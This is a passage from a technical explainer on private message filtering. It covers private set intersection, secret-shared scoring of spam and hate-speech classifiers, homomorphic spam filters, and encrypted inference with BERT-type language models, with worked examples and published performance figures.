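Ordinary PSI doesn't suit a message filter, because one party sees the matches. If the provider sees them, it learns which listed words the client used, as in the system from 2017. If the client sees them, it learns lexicon entries, and could collect the whole list by submitting enough words. A variant called circuit PSI splits each answer into shares between the parties, so they can keep computing with it. Reich and colleagues describe their protocol as PSI with a shared result, and recommend more sophisticated versions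 for larger inputs.

*Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current method that needs only one test for each message word, instead of a test for every pair.

The client first uses cuckoo hashing to place its words in a table with about 1.27 slots per word. Three hash functions give each word three possible slots. If a word is assigned to an occupied slot, it replaces the word there, which moves to another of its own three slots, and this repeats until every word has a slot. The provider puts each lexicon entry in all three of its possible slots, so any message word in the lexicon shares a slot with its matching entry.

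A slot may now contain one message word and dozens of lexicon entries. To avoid testing them all, the provider picks one random target number for the slot, say 47, and arranges that the client gets 47 if its word matches any entry there and a random number otherwise.

This arrangement needs a mask for every word. After a short exchange based on oblivious transfer, the client can compute the masks of its own words and no others, while the provider can compute the mask of any word. Suppose the slot contains "prize", with mask 30, and "gift card", with mask 85. The provider adds the target, 47, to each mask and keeps only the last two digits, giving 77 for "prize" and 32 for "gift card". It stores the results in a key-value store, a compact table that returns the right number for a stored word and a random-looking one for any other word. The client looks up "prize", gets 77 and subtracts 30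 to get 47. If its word had been "your", with mask 12, the store might have returned 91, and the client would have got 79.

The client can't tell whether 47 or 79 is the target, and the provider doesn't know which number the client has. The parties compare the client's number with the target under secret sharing, using an equality test much like the one above. For 160 words, this takes 204 tests, one per slot, compared with 832,000 for the pairwise method. Without the masks, the client could recover the lexicon by looking up a whole dictionary in the store and seeing which words returned the same number.

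The provider can attach a value to each entry, so that the parties get shares of that value if the word matches and shares of zero if it doesn't. For a spam filter, the natural value is the word's weight. For the prize message, the parties would get shares of the four matching weights and of zero for everything else, and adding these shares and the intercept would give them shares of the score. A classifier that adds up weights therefore doesn't need a separate feature vector. Ling and colleagues build a similar protocol, PSI-sum, but it reveals the total to one party, whereas a filter would keep the total in shares and reveal only its sign.

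### What current protocols cost

The data in this method grows with the sum of the two lists' lengths, not their product. With targets and masked weights of the required sizes, a store for 5,200 lexicon entries would take roughly 225 kilobytes, compared with 16 megabytes for pairwise tests on 40-bit codes. For 369 entries and an 8-word message, the store and the oblivious transfers would take about 20 kilobytes, compared with 58 kilobytes for pairwise tests. These estimates leave out the triples for the final comparisons. A short message needs more than 1.27 slots per word to keep the chance of a failed placement as low as for a longer message, but the extra slots add little data.

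Ling and colleagues measured their protocol on a laptop, with much larger sets. For ordinary PSI on 65,536 items per side, it sent about 1.6 megabytes and took 0.03 seconds on a fast local network, or 1.4 seconds at 10 megabits per second. The version with shared results takes longer because it needs another store and a comparison for every slot. It was 3.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocols of that kind on the local network and 1.7 times as fast at 10 megabits per second, and it sent about two-thirds as much data.

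Most PSI research assumes two sets of similar size, but a message is far shorter than a lexicon. Several groups have built protocols for sets of very different sizes. Ling and colleagues found that their ordinary PSI remained the fastest, even at 10 megabits per second, as long as one set was less than about 64 times the size of the other. A 369-word lexicon is 46 times as long as an 8-word message, so a word-based filter probably doesn't need a specialised protocol, if the result holds for shared output and for sets this small.

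When a blocklist holds millions of scam links or phone numbers, sending the whole store for every message would take too much data. *Unbalanced Circuit-PSI from Oblivious Key-Value Retrieval* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the store into a large part and a small part. The provider sends the small part whole. Looking up one word takes only two or three entries from the large part, and the client fetches these by private information retrieval, which hides from the provider which entries were read. The data sent therefore grows more slowly than the list. Compared with protocols designed for sets of equal size, Hao and colleagues report 1.8 to 49 times less communication and running times 1.5 to 40 times shorter, depending on the set sizes and the network. A similar hidden lookup is useful for language models, which fetch a row of numbers for each token.

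Some of the fastest protocols for comparing a small set with a much larger one show the client its matches. *Labeled Private Set Intersection From Distributed Point Function* (2025) describes a protocol that checks a single item against a list of 16.8 million, each with a 32-byte label, in 1.19 seconds. That would suit a phone checking whether a caller is a known scammer, since the client is supposed to learn the answer. With a secret lexicon, it would reveal to the client each listed word in the message and its weight. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unbalanced PSI from Client-Independent Relaxed Oblivious PRF*, also address a small client set and a large server set, but for ordinary PSI, in which the client likewise learns its matches.

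Ling and colleagues prove their circuit PSI secure only against honest-but-curious parties. Most designs of this type have the same limit, because cuckoo hashing makes it difficult to protect against cheating. Ling and colleagues know of one circuit PSI protocol that withstands malicious parties, and it runs nearly 20 times slower than an earlier honest-but-curious one. Under the SMS filter's specification, a spammer might run a modified app, so a provider that wants to meet it has to accept that slowdown or find another way to limit what a cheating client can do.

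## Scoring the features with simple classifiers

After secure feature extraction, the client and the provider hold shares of a feature vector that neither can read. To get a label, they must compute the weighted sum from the spam example and test its sign. This is faster than extracting the features, and three common kinds of classifier require almost the same calculation. Before computing the sum, the parties must convert their shares.

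### From shared bits to shared numbers

In the "free lunch" example, the parties got the shares 1 and 0 for "free", and 1 and 1 for "prize". These shares are added modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The weights need a much larger modulus, where 1 + 1 = 2, so "prize" would count twice in a message that doesn't contain it.

The remedy is the formula mentioned earlier. If xA is the client's share of a feature and xB is the provider's,

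x = xA + xB − 2 × xA × xB

The last term is zero unless both shares are 1, and then it cancels the unwanted 2. The client knows xA and the provider knows xB, so only their product needs a multiplication triple. For "prize" the product is 1. With a modulus of 16, the triple might leave the client with 9 and the provider with 8, which add up to 17 and wrap to 1. The client computes 1 − 2 × 9 = −17, which wraps to 15, and the provider computes 1 − 2 × 8 = −15, which wraps to 1. These add up to 16, which wraps to 0, the right answer.

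In the protocol of Reich and colleagues, each party first splits its own bit into two random shares. Resende and colleagues skip this step and treat the client's bit as the shares xA and 0, and the provider's bit as 0 and xB. This is safe because the triple hides both bits during the multiplication. The conversion takes one round and, with 64-bit numbers, 32 bytes per lexicon entry. The total is 12 kilobytes for 369 entries and 166 kilobytes for 5,200, regardless of message length.

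### Logistic regression

The provider converts its weights to whole numbers and splits them into shares. The parties multiply each shared weight by the matching shared feature, using one triple per multiplication, and each party then adds up its shares of the results locally.

In the invented spam model, with weights multiplied by ten and a modulus of 256, the numbers 128 to 255 stand for negative numbers. The prize message again scores 7. The client might hold 200 and the provider 63, which add up to 263 and wrap to 7. The lunch invitation scores −28, which wraps to 228. In eight binary digits, 7 is 00000111 and 228 is 11100100, so the first digit gives the label, with 0 for spam and 1 for not spam. The parties compute shares of that digit with the carry-by-carry addition described earlier, without reconstructing the rest of the score. The party meant to learn the label then receives the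 other party's share of it.

The product of two scaled numbers contains the scaling factor twice, and the parties would need another protocol to remove the extra one. Resende and colleagues avoid this step by using features that are 0 or 1, so they only add scaled numbers or multiply them by 0 or 1.

### Boosted one-question trees

AdaBoost is a training method that builds many small models one after another, each concentrating on the examples that the previous ones got wrong, and then adds up their votes. Reich and colleagues use the smallest possible decision trees, which ask one question each: does the message contain this word? Each answer carries votes for both labels, and a more reliable tree gets larger votes. Two invented trees might look like this:

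| Question | Answer | Votes for "spam" | Votes for "not spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "prize" in the message? | No | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| | Yes | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Is "lunch" in the message? | No | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the protocol read only the row matching each answer, as an ordinary program would, the choice of row would reveal the answer. The parties instead make a list with two entries per tree, (1 − x₁, x₁, 1 − x₂, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the hidden features. Subtracting from 1 needs no communication. For the prize message, the list is (0, 1, 0, 1).

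They then compute two dot products, each by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The list gives 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 with the spam votes and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 with the other column. A secure comparison reveals only that the spam total is larger. For "Are you free for lunch?" the list is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the totals are 0.8 and 2.2.

The provider could simplify this by subtracting the columns before the protocol starts. "Prize" moves the margin between the labels from −0.8 to 1.6, a change of 2.4. "Lunch" moves it from 0.2 to −0.6, a change of −0.8. With neither word present, the margin is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. The prize message therefore gets 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0, the same margin as 2.0 − 1.0. Trees that each test a single yes-or-no feature also add up to a weighted sum, so the logistic regression protocol can run them with one dot product and one sign test.

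### Naive Bayes

To train a naive Bayes classifier, the provider measures how common each word is in spam and in ordinary messages, and how common spam is overall. To classify a message, it multiplies the probabilities for each label and picks the label with the larger product. The method is called naive because it assumes, incorrectly, that words occur independently of one another.

Multiplying many small probabilities can give a number too small for a computer to store, so programmers add logarithms instead. Adding logarithms also suits secret sharing, because the provider can take the logarithms in advance and the parties can add shares without communicating. The word probabilities in the next table are invented, but the first row comes from the 5,574 text messages that Resende and colleagues used.

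| | Spam | Logarithm | Not spam | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages | 0.134 | −2.01 | 0.866 | −0.14 |
| "prize" | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| "lunch" | 0.0005 | −7.60 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Total | | −13.52 | | −14.65 |

The spam total is larger, so a message with both words counts as spam. A word that never occurred in spam would have a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the provider adds 1 to every count.

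For each listed word that the message lacks, their protocol also adds the logarithm of one minus the word's probability. This logarithm is close to zero for a rare word. The protocol multiplies every logarithm by 2³⁴, about 17 billion, before dropping the fraction, so rounding hardly affects the result.

As written, the protocol needs four products per lexicon entry, one for "present" and one for "absent" under each label. Subtracting the columns first would again reduce this to one product per entry, with a weight of 7.60 − 3.91 = 3.69 for "prize" and −0.69 for "lunch".

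The published formula for the protocol's communication has no term for these products, so the 31 kilobytes given earlier for an 8-word message and 369 entries is too low. One product per entry adds about 12 kilobytes, and four per entry add about 47.

### Hate speech in tweets

Reich and colleagues tested logistic regression and boosted trees on their 10,000 tweets with five-fold cross-validation. They split the tweets into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The times below are for their Rust program. The client and the provider each ran on a cloud machine with 36 virtual processors, and a gigabit network connected the two machines.

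| Model | Lexicon | Accuracy | Extraction | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50 words | 72.4% | 0.915 s | 0.038 s |
| Logistic regression | 50 words and pairs | 73.8% | 2.583 s | 0.041 s |
| Logistic regression | 500 words | 73.4% | 9.227 s | 0.041 s |
| Boosted trees | 500 words | 73.9% | 9.227 s | 0.066 s |
| Boosted trees | 500 words and pairs | 74.4% | 25.685 s | 0.066 s |

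Scoring took 4% of the fastest run's 0.95 seconds and 0.3% of the most accurate run's 25.8 seconds. It was much slower in the earlier Java program, taking 3.7 seconds for logistic regression with 50 words.

The researchers report that using the full list of words and pairs took 5,397 seconds per tweet, and that keeping only the best 50 did not reduce accuracy.

The accuracy figures look weaker given that 60% of the tweets are hateful. Out of 10,000 tweets, a program that labels every tweet hateful makes 4,000 mistakes, the 50-word model makes 2,760, and the best model makes 2,560. The best model takes 27 times as long as the 50-word model and makes 200 fewer mistakes. With this many tweets, chance alone shifts a result by around 0.4 percentage points, so most of the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

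The researchers say they weren't aiming for the highest accuracy. They also don't report how many of the errors were hateful tweets the model missed and how many were harmless tweets it flagged. A platform that suspends accounts based on the label would need to know both numbers.

### Spam in text messages

Resende and colleagues ran their naive Bayes filter on the same type of cloud machine, again with five-fold cross-validation. They report a "false positive rate" of 17.94% and a "false negative rate" of 0.87% for the largest lexicon. In spam filtering, a false positive is normally an ordinary message that the filter blocks. A filter that blocked 18% of ordinary messages would be useless, so the figures are worth checking.

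The collection has 747 spam messages and 4,827 ordinary ones. Under the normal reading, the filter would block 17.94% of the ordinary messages, or 866, and miss 0.87% of the spam, or about 6. That makes 872 errors in 5,574 messages, an accuracy of 84.3%, but the paper reports 96.8%. With the rates the other way round, the filter misses 134 spam messages and blocks 42 ordinary ones, which makes 176 errors and matches the reported accuracy. The other three rows of results are also consistent only this way round, so the paper must have swapped the names of the two rates.

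| Lexicon | Accuracy | Spam missed | Ordinary messages blocked | Time, 8 words | Time, 160 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 369 | 95.5% | 28.52% | 0.79% | 21 ms | 121 ms |
| 484 | 96.2% | 22.22% | 0.89% | 22 ms | 134 ms |
| 688 | 96.4% | 21.15% | 0.87% | 33 ms | 147 ms |
| 5,200 | 96.8% | 17.94% | 0.87% | 125 ms | 334 ms |

Accuracy is a poor measure of the difference between these rows because spam is rare in the collection, so a program that calls every message ordinary already gets 86.6%. Between the smallest and the largest lexicon, accuracy rises by only 1.3 points, but the number of missed spam messages falls from 213 to 134. An 8-word message takes about a tenth of a second longer with the largest lexicon than with the smallest.

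The paper gives 8 words as the average length of a spam message, but that is its average for ordinary messages. A typical spam message has nearly 15 words and takes closer to 35 milliseconds than 21 with the smallest lexicon. This is still fast, partly because the machines were on the same local network. On a phone connection with a 50-millisecond delay, the protocol's roughly 13 rounds alone would take about 0.65 seconds, which is fine for a filter that runs when a message arrives. Neither group reports how long the trusted initializer needs to make and deliver the triples.

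Boosted trees and logistic regression came within half a percentage point of naive Bayes in accuracy on these messages. The paper that introduced the collection reported a better result, 97.6%, with a support vector machine on unencrypted messages. If the paper's rates are read the same way, that classifier blocked only about 9 ordinary messages, compared with 42 for naive Bayes. If it was linear, it also computes a weighted sum, and the same protocol could run it.

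### Pretzel, a filter for encrypted e-mail

People who lose their provider's spam filter when they switch to end-to-end encryption could each train one on their own mail, but Demertzis, Froelicher and colleagues (2022) point out in *i-SEAL2* that one person usually has too few messages to train an accurate filter. Pretzel, by Gupta and colleagues, keeps the provider's model and protects it.

An e-mail is much longer than a text message. In the Gmail account of one of the researchers, the average e-mail had 692 features, and spam lexicons can run to five million entries, partly because spammers use spellings such as "FR33" for "FREE". Testing every feature against every lexicon entry, as Reich and colleagues do, would require 3.5 billion equality tests and more than 20 gigabytes of traffic for one e-mail.

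Pretzel therefore reveals the lexicon to the client and hides only the weights. The client's device adds up the encrypted weights of the words it finds, and a garbled circuit tests the sign of the total. A spammer can see which words are on the list, but a list of five million words reveals little about which ones matter.

Sorting e-mails by topic for advertising is harder because each topic needs its own score. Google's public list had 2,208 topics, and with 2,048 of them the protocol sent 8 megabytes per e-mail. Most of that data was used to find the largest score inside the garbled circuit.

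Gupta and colleagues narrow the search with a rough public classifier, which the client runs on its own device to pick, say, 20 candidate topics. The client computes encrypted scores for every topic from the provider's secret model, then masks the 20 candidates' scores and sends them to the provider. The provider decrypts the masked scores without knowing which topics they belong to. The garbled circuit then finds the largest score and reveals only its topic to the provider.

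This works if the right topic is usually among the candidates, and the rough classifier doesn't need much training for that. The researchers trained it on only 1% of the training stories from a news archive with 296 topics. In 95.9% of cases, its 20 candidates included the topic that a fully trained model would have chosen, compared with 79.6% for five candidates.

| | Spam filter | Topics, 20 candidates |
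|---|---|---|
| Provider's processor time, compared with no protection | 0.65 times | 1.78 times |
| Extra data per e-mail | 19.6 kB | 402 kB |
| Storage on the client's device | 183.5 MB | 720.7 MB |
| Client's processor time, long e-mail | 358 ms | Under 500 ms |
| Extra data per day, 150 e-mails | About 3 MB | About 60 MB |

The storage figures are for five million spam features and 20,000 topic features. The paper's headline figure of up to 5.4 times the resource use of an unprotected service refers to network traffic, since 402 kilobytes is 5.4 times the size of an average e-mail. The provider's processing increases by much less.

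For spam, the provider usually does less work with Pretzel than with an unprotected filter. An unprotected filter looks up every word, while Pretzel's provider does one decryption and its part of one comparison, whatever the length of the e-mail. This saving disappears for short e-mails, and with 200 features the provider needs 2.7 times as much processor time as an unprotected filter. The client's device does the rest of the work, which takes less than a minute a day for spam.

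The spam filter classified 98.1% to 99.4% of messages correctly on three collections of e-mail. Its classifiers are as simple as those tested on tweets and text messages, but an e-mail gives them far more words to use.

Phones have become much faster and gained much more storage since Pretzel was published in 2016, but 720 megabytes for topic classification would still be a lot to ask of users to improve advertisements.

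### Choosing features to suit the protocol

Software that works on readable text scores a message quickly because most of the message's features are zero. If 8 of its words are on a list of 5,200, the program adds 8 weights and ignores the rest. A protocol that computes on shares has to process all 5,200 entries, since skipping one would reveal that it was zero.

In *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), Damie, Peter and colleagues argue that no efficient secure protocol can avoid this unless something about the zeros is public, such as how many non-zero entries each row has. Their method stores only the non-zero values and their positions, all as shares, and reduces communication by a factor of up to 1,000 on realistic problems.

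It is designed for groups of servers that process data from many people, so it is more useful for training a model than for labelling one message. For a single pair of lists, they say the ordinary dot product is unbeatable when most of the servers are honest. In a message filter, the public fact would be the number of words in the message, which the provider learns anyway unless the client pads the message. The circuit PSI method described earlier uses this fact when it adds up weights by message word instead of by lexicon entry.

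The most direct saving is a shorter lexicon, but how a provider chooses the words matters too. Reich and colleagues ranked words by how well each one separates hateful tweets from others. Resende and colleagues kept the most common words, for example those that occurred more than 19 times for the 369-word list, and found that cutting the list further made it miss much more spam. A common word isn't necessarily an informative one, so a list of the same length chosen differently might catch some of the spam that theirs misses. Reich and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion from their experiments, that a model which is the obvious choice for readable text may be useless inside a protocol.

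A provider may not need to keep its whole model secret. If it can publish the word list or the method for computing features, the client's device can extract the features. Extraction took more than 93% of the time in the hate-speech experiments with the Rust program. Two systems from 2026 use this approach with homomorphic encryption.

### Homomorphic filters in 2026

*Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon, Kang and Jang, 2026) presents a spam filter in which the provider does nearly all the computation. The filter uses fastText, a simple classifier that averages the embeddings of a text's words and applies a linear model to the average. Because every step is linear, the provider can compute each word's contribution to the score in advance. Classifying an e-mail then means looking up one stored score per word for each label and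 adding them up.

Looking up a score is difficult when the word is encrypted, because the provider can't use an encrypted number as a position in a table. A 2024 method built an encrypted list with a 1 at the right position and 0 everywhere else, which takes an equality test for every position. Cheon and colleagues replace the table with a formula.

Suppose there are only two words, "free" with the score 1.2 and "lunch" with −1.5. The client encrypts x = 1 for "free" or x = −1 for "lunch", and the provider computes −0.15 + 1.35 × x under encryption, which gives the right score for either word. A table with 256 entries needs the powers of x up to x²⁵⁵, and the actual method uses cosines to keep rounding errors small. The system keeps its tables this short by describing each word with four numbers from 0 to 255 and looking up each number in its own table.

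On about 34,000 e-mails from the Enron-Spam collection, the average time per e-mail fell from 9.1 seconds with the 2024 method to 0.083 seconds with the new one. The model is 98.87% accurate, measured without encryption. The 0.083 seconds is an average over a batch of 256 e-mails, which takes 21 seconds on one processor thread. All 256 must be encrypted under the same key, which suits a company checking its staff's mail better than a person who gets 150 e-mails a day.

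The client also needs the four numbers that stand for each word. Because training sets those numbers along with the scores, words that share most of their numbers will tend to have similar scores, which may help a spammer a little.

In *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval*, Kaur, Cachet and colleagues (2026) leave even more of the work to the client. Their system checks whether a health claim is misleading. The client's device runs two language models on the text, adds features based on word frequencies, and encrypts the resulting 1,324 numbers. The provider multiplies them by its secret weights under encryption, adds the intercept and returns the encrypted score.

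On a laptop, encrypting, scoring and decrypting took 122 milliseconds per query, not counting the time to run the language models, and used 2.13 megabytes of traffic. Accuracy was 97.1% on 1,081 test items, 83% of which were true. Encryption changed none of the reported figures. Accuracy with the word-frequency features alone was 94.2%, so adding the language models removed about half of the errors.

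The client decrypts the score and compares it with the threshold. This avoids doing the difficult comparison under encryption, but every query reveals far more about the weights to the client than one bit would. Cheon and colleagues also return scores instead of a label. Both systems are much simpler than the protocols for tweets and text messages because they hide less of the model.

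## Running language models under encryption

In both of those systems, the provider's secret is small, either a table of word scores or a single list of weights. If the secret is a language model, the provider has to run the whole model on a message it can't read. For a message of 128 tokens, even a fairly small language model does about 11 billion multiplications, compared with six for the invented spam model. Two earlier designs avoid most of this computation by giving the client part of the work.

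### Leaving part of the model to the client

*PrivFT* (Al Badawi, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) ran fastText, the simple classifier that Cheon and colleagues later used, on encrypted text. The client's device counts how often each entry of a public dictionary occurs in the message. The dictionary has 500,000 entries, including groups of two and three neighbouring words, so almost all the counts are zero. The device encrypts the whole list of counts and sends it to the provider, which multiplies the encrypted counts by its table of embeddings (50 numbers per entry) and divides by the number of words to get an average. The provider then multiplies the average by a second table to get a score for each label. The client decrypts the scores and picks the largest.

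The provider only adds encrypted numbers and multiplies them by numbers it knows, so encryption doesn't reduce the accuracy. On film reviews, PrivFT labelled 91.5% correctly as positive or negative, compared with 96.2% for XLNet, one of the best language models of the time. Classifying a message took 0.23 to 0.66 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), or 4 to 8 seconds on ordinary processors. The paper's comparison with the 74.4% accuracy that Reich and colleagues reached means little, because the two groups classified different texts and PrivFT gives the client the dictionary that Reich and colleagues worked to hide.

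The client also sends the number of words unencrypted, so that the provider can compute the average. The client could avoid this leak by doing the division itself after decrypting, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which one is largest.

The paper reports an upload of 384 megabytes, but its formula gives the size in bits. Each encrypted block takes 2 × 8,192 × 200 bits, so the 123 blocks total 403 million bits, or about 50 megabytes. Uploading them at 10 megabits per second would still take about 40 seconds, even though the list they encrypt is nearly all zeros.

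Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Classification on BERT Embeddings with Homomorphic Encryption*, moved more of the work to the client. The client's device runs Sentence-BERT, a public language model that turns a text into 768 numbers, and encrypts the result. The provider trains a logistic regression on encrypted examples from the client and runs it under encryption, so it can read neither the messages nor the classifier's weights. This design is better suited to a company that rents computing power to classify its own messages than to a provider with a secret filter. Such a provider could still divide the work this way but use weights it knows, as Kaur and colleagues later did.

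On tweets that people had labelled for hate speech, the encrypted classifier had an F1 score of 0.636, and the same classifier without encryption scored 0.644. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in a score from 0 to 1. Adding random noise to the embeddings instead of encrypting them gave 0.607 with the least noise and 0.334 with the most. On a small collection of YouTube comments, the encrypted classifier detected spam with 90.8% accuracy and the unencrypted one with 91.3%, a difference of one comment in a test set of 196. Training took under 8 minutes on one GPU, while PrivFT took five days on eight GPUs with the same collection and reached 86.3%.

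This split works only if the provider is willing to give the client the language model. Even then, the client sees exactly what goes into the secret classifier, which may make the classifier easier to copy. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the advantage this gives a copier by using features from several depths of the public network instead of only its last layer. In the attacks tested, access to the public network did not significantly help an attacker copy the classifier. The system answered in 0.4 to 2.2 seconds with at most 10.8 megabytes of traffic, but it was tested on images and audio, not text.

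### One layer of a BERT-type model

A provider that has trained the whole language model on its own data can't hand most of the model to the client, so it has to run every layer under cryptographic protection. BERT-base, a common test model, has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers.

The first step is to look up those numbers in a table. This is fast in an ordinary program, but here the provider must not learn which row the client needs. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests the hidden token for equality against every entry in the vocabulary. This gives a hidden list with a 1 at the matching entry and 0s elsewhere, and multiplying the list by the table picks out the right row. Reich and colleagues use the same kind of test to match words. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a 128-token message needs about 3.9 million tests.

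According to Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, most systems assume that the embedding lookup has already happened. If the client does the lookup, it must have the embedding table, which is part of the provider's model. Otherwise, the published running time leaves out the lookup.

Each layer then uses attention to update each token based on the others. The model multiplies each token's numbers by three sets of weights to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update "free" in "Are you free for lunch?", it multiplies the numbers in the query of "free" by the matching numbers in each token's key and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. Suppose the scores are 2 for "lunch", 1 for "free" itself and −1 for "for", ignoring the other tokens. The softmax function turns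 these into positive shares that add up to 1, here 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The new version of "free" is a mixture of the three values in those proportions, so it consists mostly of the value of "lunch". BERT-base does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, with different weights.

The feed-forward part then widens each token's list from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a function called GELU to each, and shrinks the list back to 768. GELU turns large negative numbers into almost 0 and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Twice per layer, layer normalisation subtracts the average of each token's list from its numbers and divides them by the list's spread, so that they don't grow from layer to layer.

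| Step | Work in one layer for 128 tokens |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the message's numbers by the model's weights | 906 million multiplications |
| Multiplying queries by keys, and attention shares by values | 25 million multiplications |
| Softmax | 197,000 exponentials, 1,536 divisions |
| GELU | 393,000 evaluations |
| Layer normalisation | 256 inverse square roots |

Without encryption, the last three rows account for less than 0.1% of the operations. On secret shares, they account for most of the work. The widening step takes 302 million multiplications, but with a matrix triple the parties need only one round, in which they open a masked copy of the message's 98,304 numbers and a masked copy of the weights that they can open once and keep. GELU then processes the 393,216 results, each of which needs three comparisons and about seven multiplications in Dong and colleagues' method. GELU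 and softmax together need about 1.6 million comparisons per layer and 19 million for the whole model, compared with one for the spam filter.

Under homomorphic encryption, the length of the chain of successive multiplications matters most for running time. Garimella and colleagues timed one feed-forward layer of GPT-2, which is about the same size as BERT-base. The layer took 62 seconds with GELU and 15 seconds without it, because the layer without GELU needs no bootstrapping. When they also merged the two remaining matrices into one, the time fell to 5 seconds.

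Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) point out in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that secret sharing and homomorphic encryption have different bottlenecks. GELU is the main bottleneck for secret sharing because it requires so much traffic between the parties, but homomorphic encryption can replace it with a fairly short polynomial. Layer normalisation is a bigger problem than GELU under homomorphic encryption, because its inverse square root takes a long chain of multiplications.

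### What approximation does to accuracy

Protocols rarely compute these functions exactly. Dong and colleagues split the GELU curve into four pieces: 0 below −4, a degree-3 polynomial from −4 to −1.95, a degree-6 polynomial from −1.95 to 3, and x above 3. At x = 1, this gives 0.833 instead of the exact 0.841. The parties must compute every piece and use hidden comparison results to select the right one because, as with the boosted trees, revealing the choice would leak information about the input.

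The approximation uses separate pieces because a polynomial can be very inaccurate outside the range it was made for. At x = 6, the degree-6 polynomial gives about 51, while GELU gives 6. Choosing a piece requires comparisons, which are very slow under homomorphic encryption, so one polynomial has to cover every value the model might produce. This is presumably why Garimella and colleagues use degree 127.

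For softmax, Dong and colleagues first subtract the largest score, so that every number is zero or negative. They then replace the exponential of x with (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings, or with 0 if x is below −14. In the lunch example, this gives shares of 0.712, 0.258 and 0.030 instead of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

These errors had almost no effect on the labels. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, BERT-base was 91.6% accurate with and without protection. Across three models and three tests, no score changed by more than 0.011. Changing the model's design is riskier. An earlier system, MPCFormer, replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind. When Dong and colleagues made that change in an unprotected BERT-base, its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.616 to −0.020, where 0 is no better than guessing.

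Retraining can recover some of the accuracy lost to approximation, since the model learns to work with it. This may explain two conflicting reports on BOLT, a system that fine-tunes its model. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) lists BOLT at 89.95% and the unprotected model at 90.00%. But *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (2024) measured an F1 score of 86.7 with BOLT's approximations, 89.8 for the unprotected model and 89.1 for its own method, which needs no fine-tuning. A provider that can't retrain its model should expect results closer to the second set.

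Low-degree polynomials don't necessarily reduce accuracy much. *Nimbus* (2024) reports an average loss of 0.08% with them. But when Garimella and colleagues trained GPT-2 models without GELU altogether, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose from 2.69 to 3.38. They didn't test whether removing GELU would harm a classifier as much.

### Splitting the model among several servers

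Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 24 work mainly on secret shares, including Dong and colleagues' PUMA. PUMA uses three servers, which can all be separate from the client and the provider. The client splits its tokens into shares, the provider does the same with its weights, and the servers return shares of the result to the client.

In three-server systems, each number is the sum of three pieces, and each server holds two of them. With a modulus of 16, the number 5 might be 11 + 4 + 6, and the number 3 might be 14 + 2 + 3. One server holds 11 and 4, the next 4 and 6, and the last 6 and 11, and they hold the pieces of 3 in the same way. Multiplying 5 by 3 means adding up nine products of pieces. For each product, some server holds both pieces, so each server can compute and add up three products alone. The servers get 8, 0 and 7, which add up to 15. Each server then masks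 its result and sends it to a neighbour, so that each again holds two pieces of the answer. This needs no multiplication triples, which is a large part of why these systems are fast.

PUMA ran BERT-base on a 128-token message in 33.9 seconds, using three servers that each held shares of the message and the model. Each server had 32 virtual processors and no GPU, and together they exchanged 10.8 gigabytes over a 5-gigabit network with a one-millisecond round trip. This design suits phones because nearly all the traffic runs between the servers, and the phone only sends shares of its tokens. However, it requires extra trust, because any two of the servers could pool their shares and read the message and the model.

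Softmax also causes long delays on slow connections. Kei and Chow (2025) explain that the usual method finds the largest score first, which takes more rounds of communication as the list gets longer. Finding the largest of 128 scores by comparing pairs and keeping the larger of each takes seven stages. At seven rounds per comparison, the 12 layers of BERT-base need 588 rounds for this step alone, or 29 seconds on a phone connection with a 50-millisecond delay per round. Their method, *SHAFT*, restricts the scores to a fixed range and computes softmax in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the list's length.

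In SIGMA, a trusted dealer gives the parties keys in advance, which let them do comparisons while exchanging very little data. SIGMA has run a model with 13 billion parameters in 38 seconds on GPUs, not counting the dealer's work. According to Das and colleagues, the keys for a single query take up 255 to 419 gigabytes, depending on the size of the model.

Most of these protocols assume honest-but-curious parties. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that also withstands a malicious party. They report that its online phase is about as fast as those of leading honest-but-curious systems, including BOLT and SHAFT, and sometimes faster.

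### Switching between encryption and shares

Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret shares for everything else, and they need only the client and the provider. The client keeps the decryption key and sends encrypted numbers to the provider. The provider multiplies them by its weights, adds a random mask to each result, as in Pretzel, and sends the masked results back. The client decrypts them. Its masked values and the provider's masks are now secret shares of the results, which the two can use to compute GELU or softmax. To return to encryption, the client encrypts its shares and sends them to the provider, which adds its own shares to them.

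BOLT, from 2024, works this way. According to *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference*, BOLT took 185 seconds to run BERT-base on the MRPC test and sent 25.7 gigabytes over a 3-gigabit connection with a 0.8-millisecond delay. The client's device is one of the two parties, so all of that data passes through its connection. On a 100-megabit line, the transfer alone would take 34 minutes.

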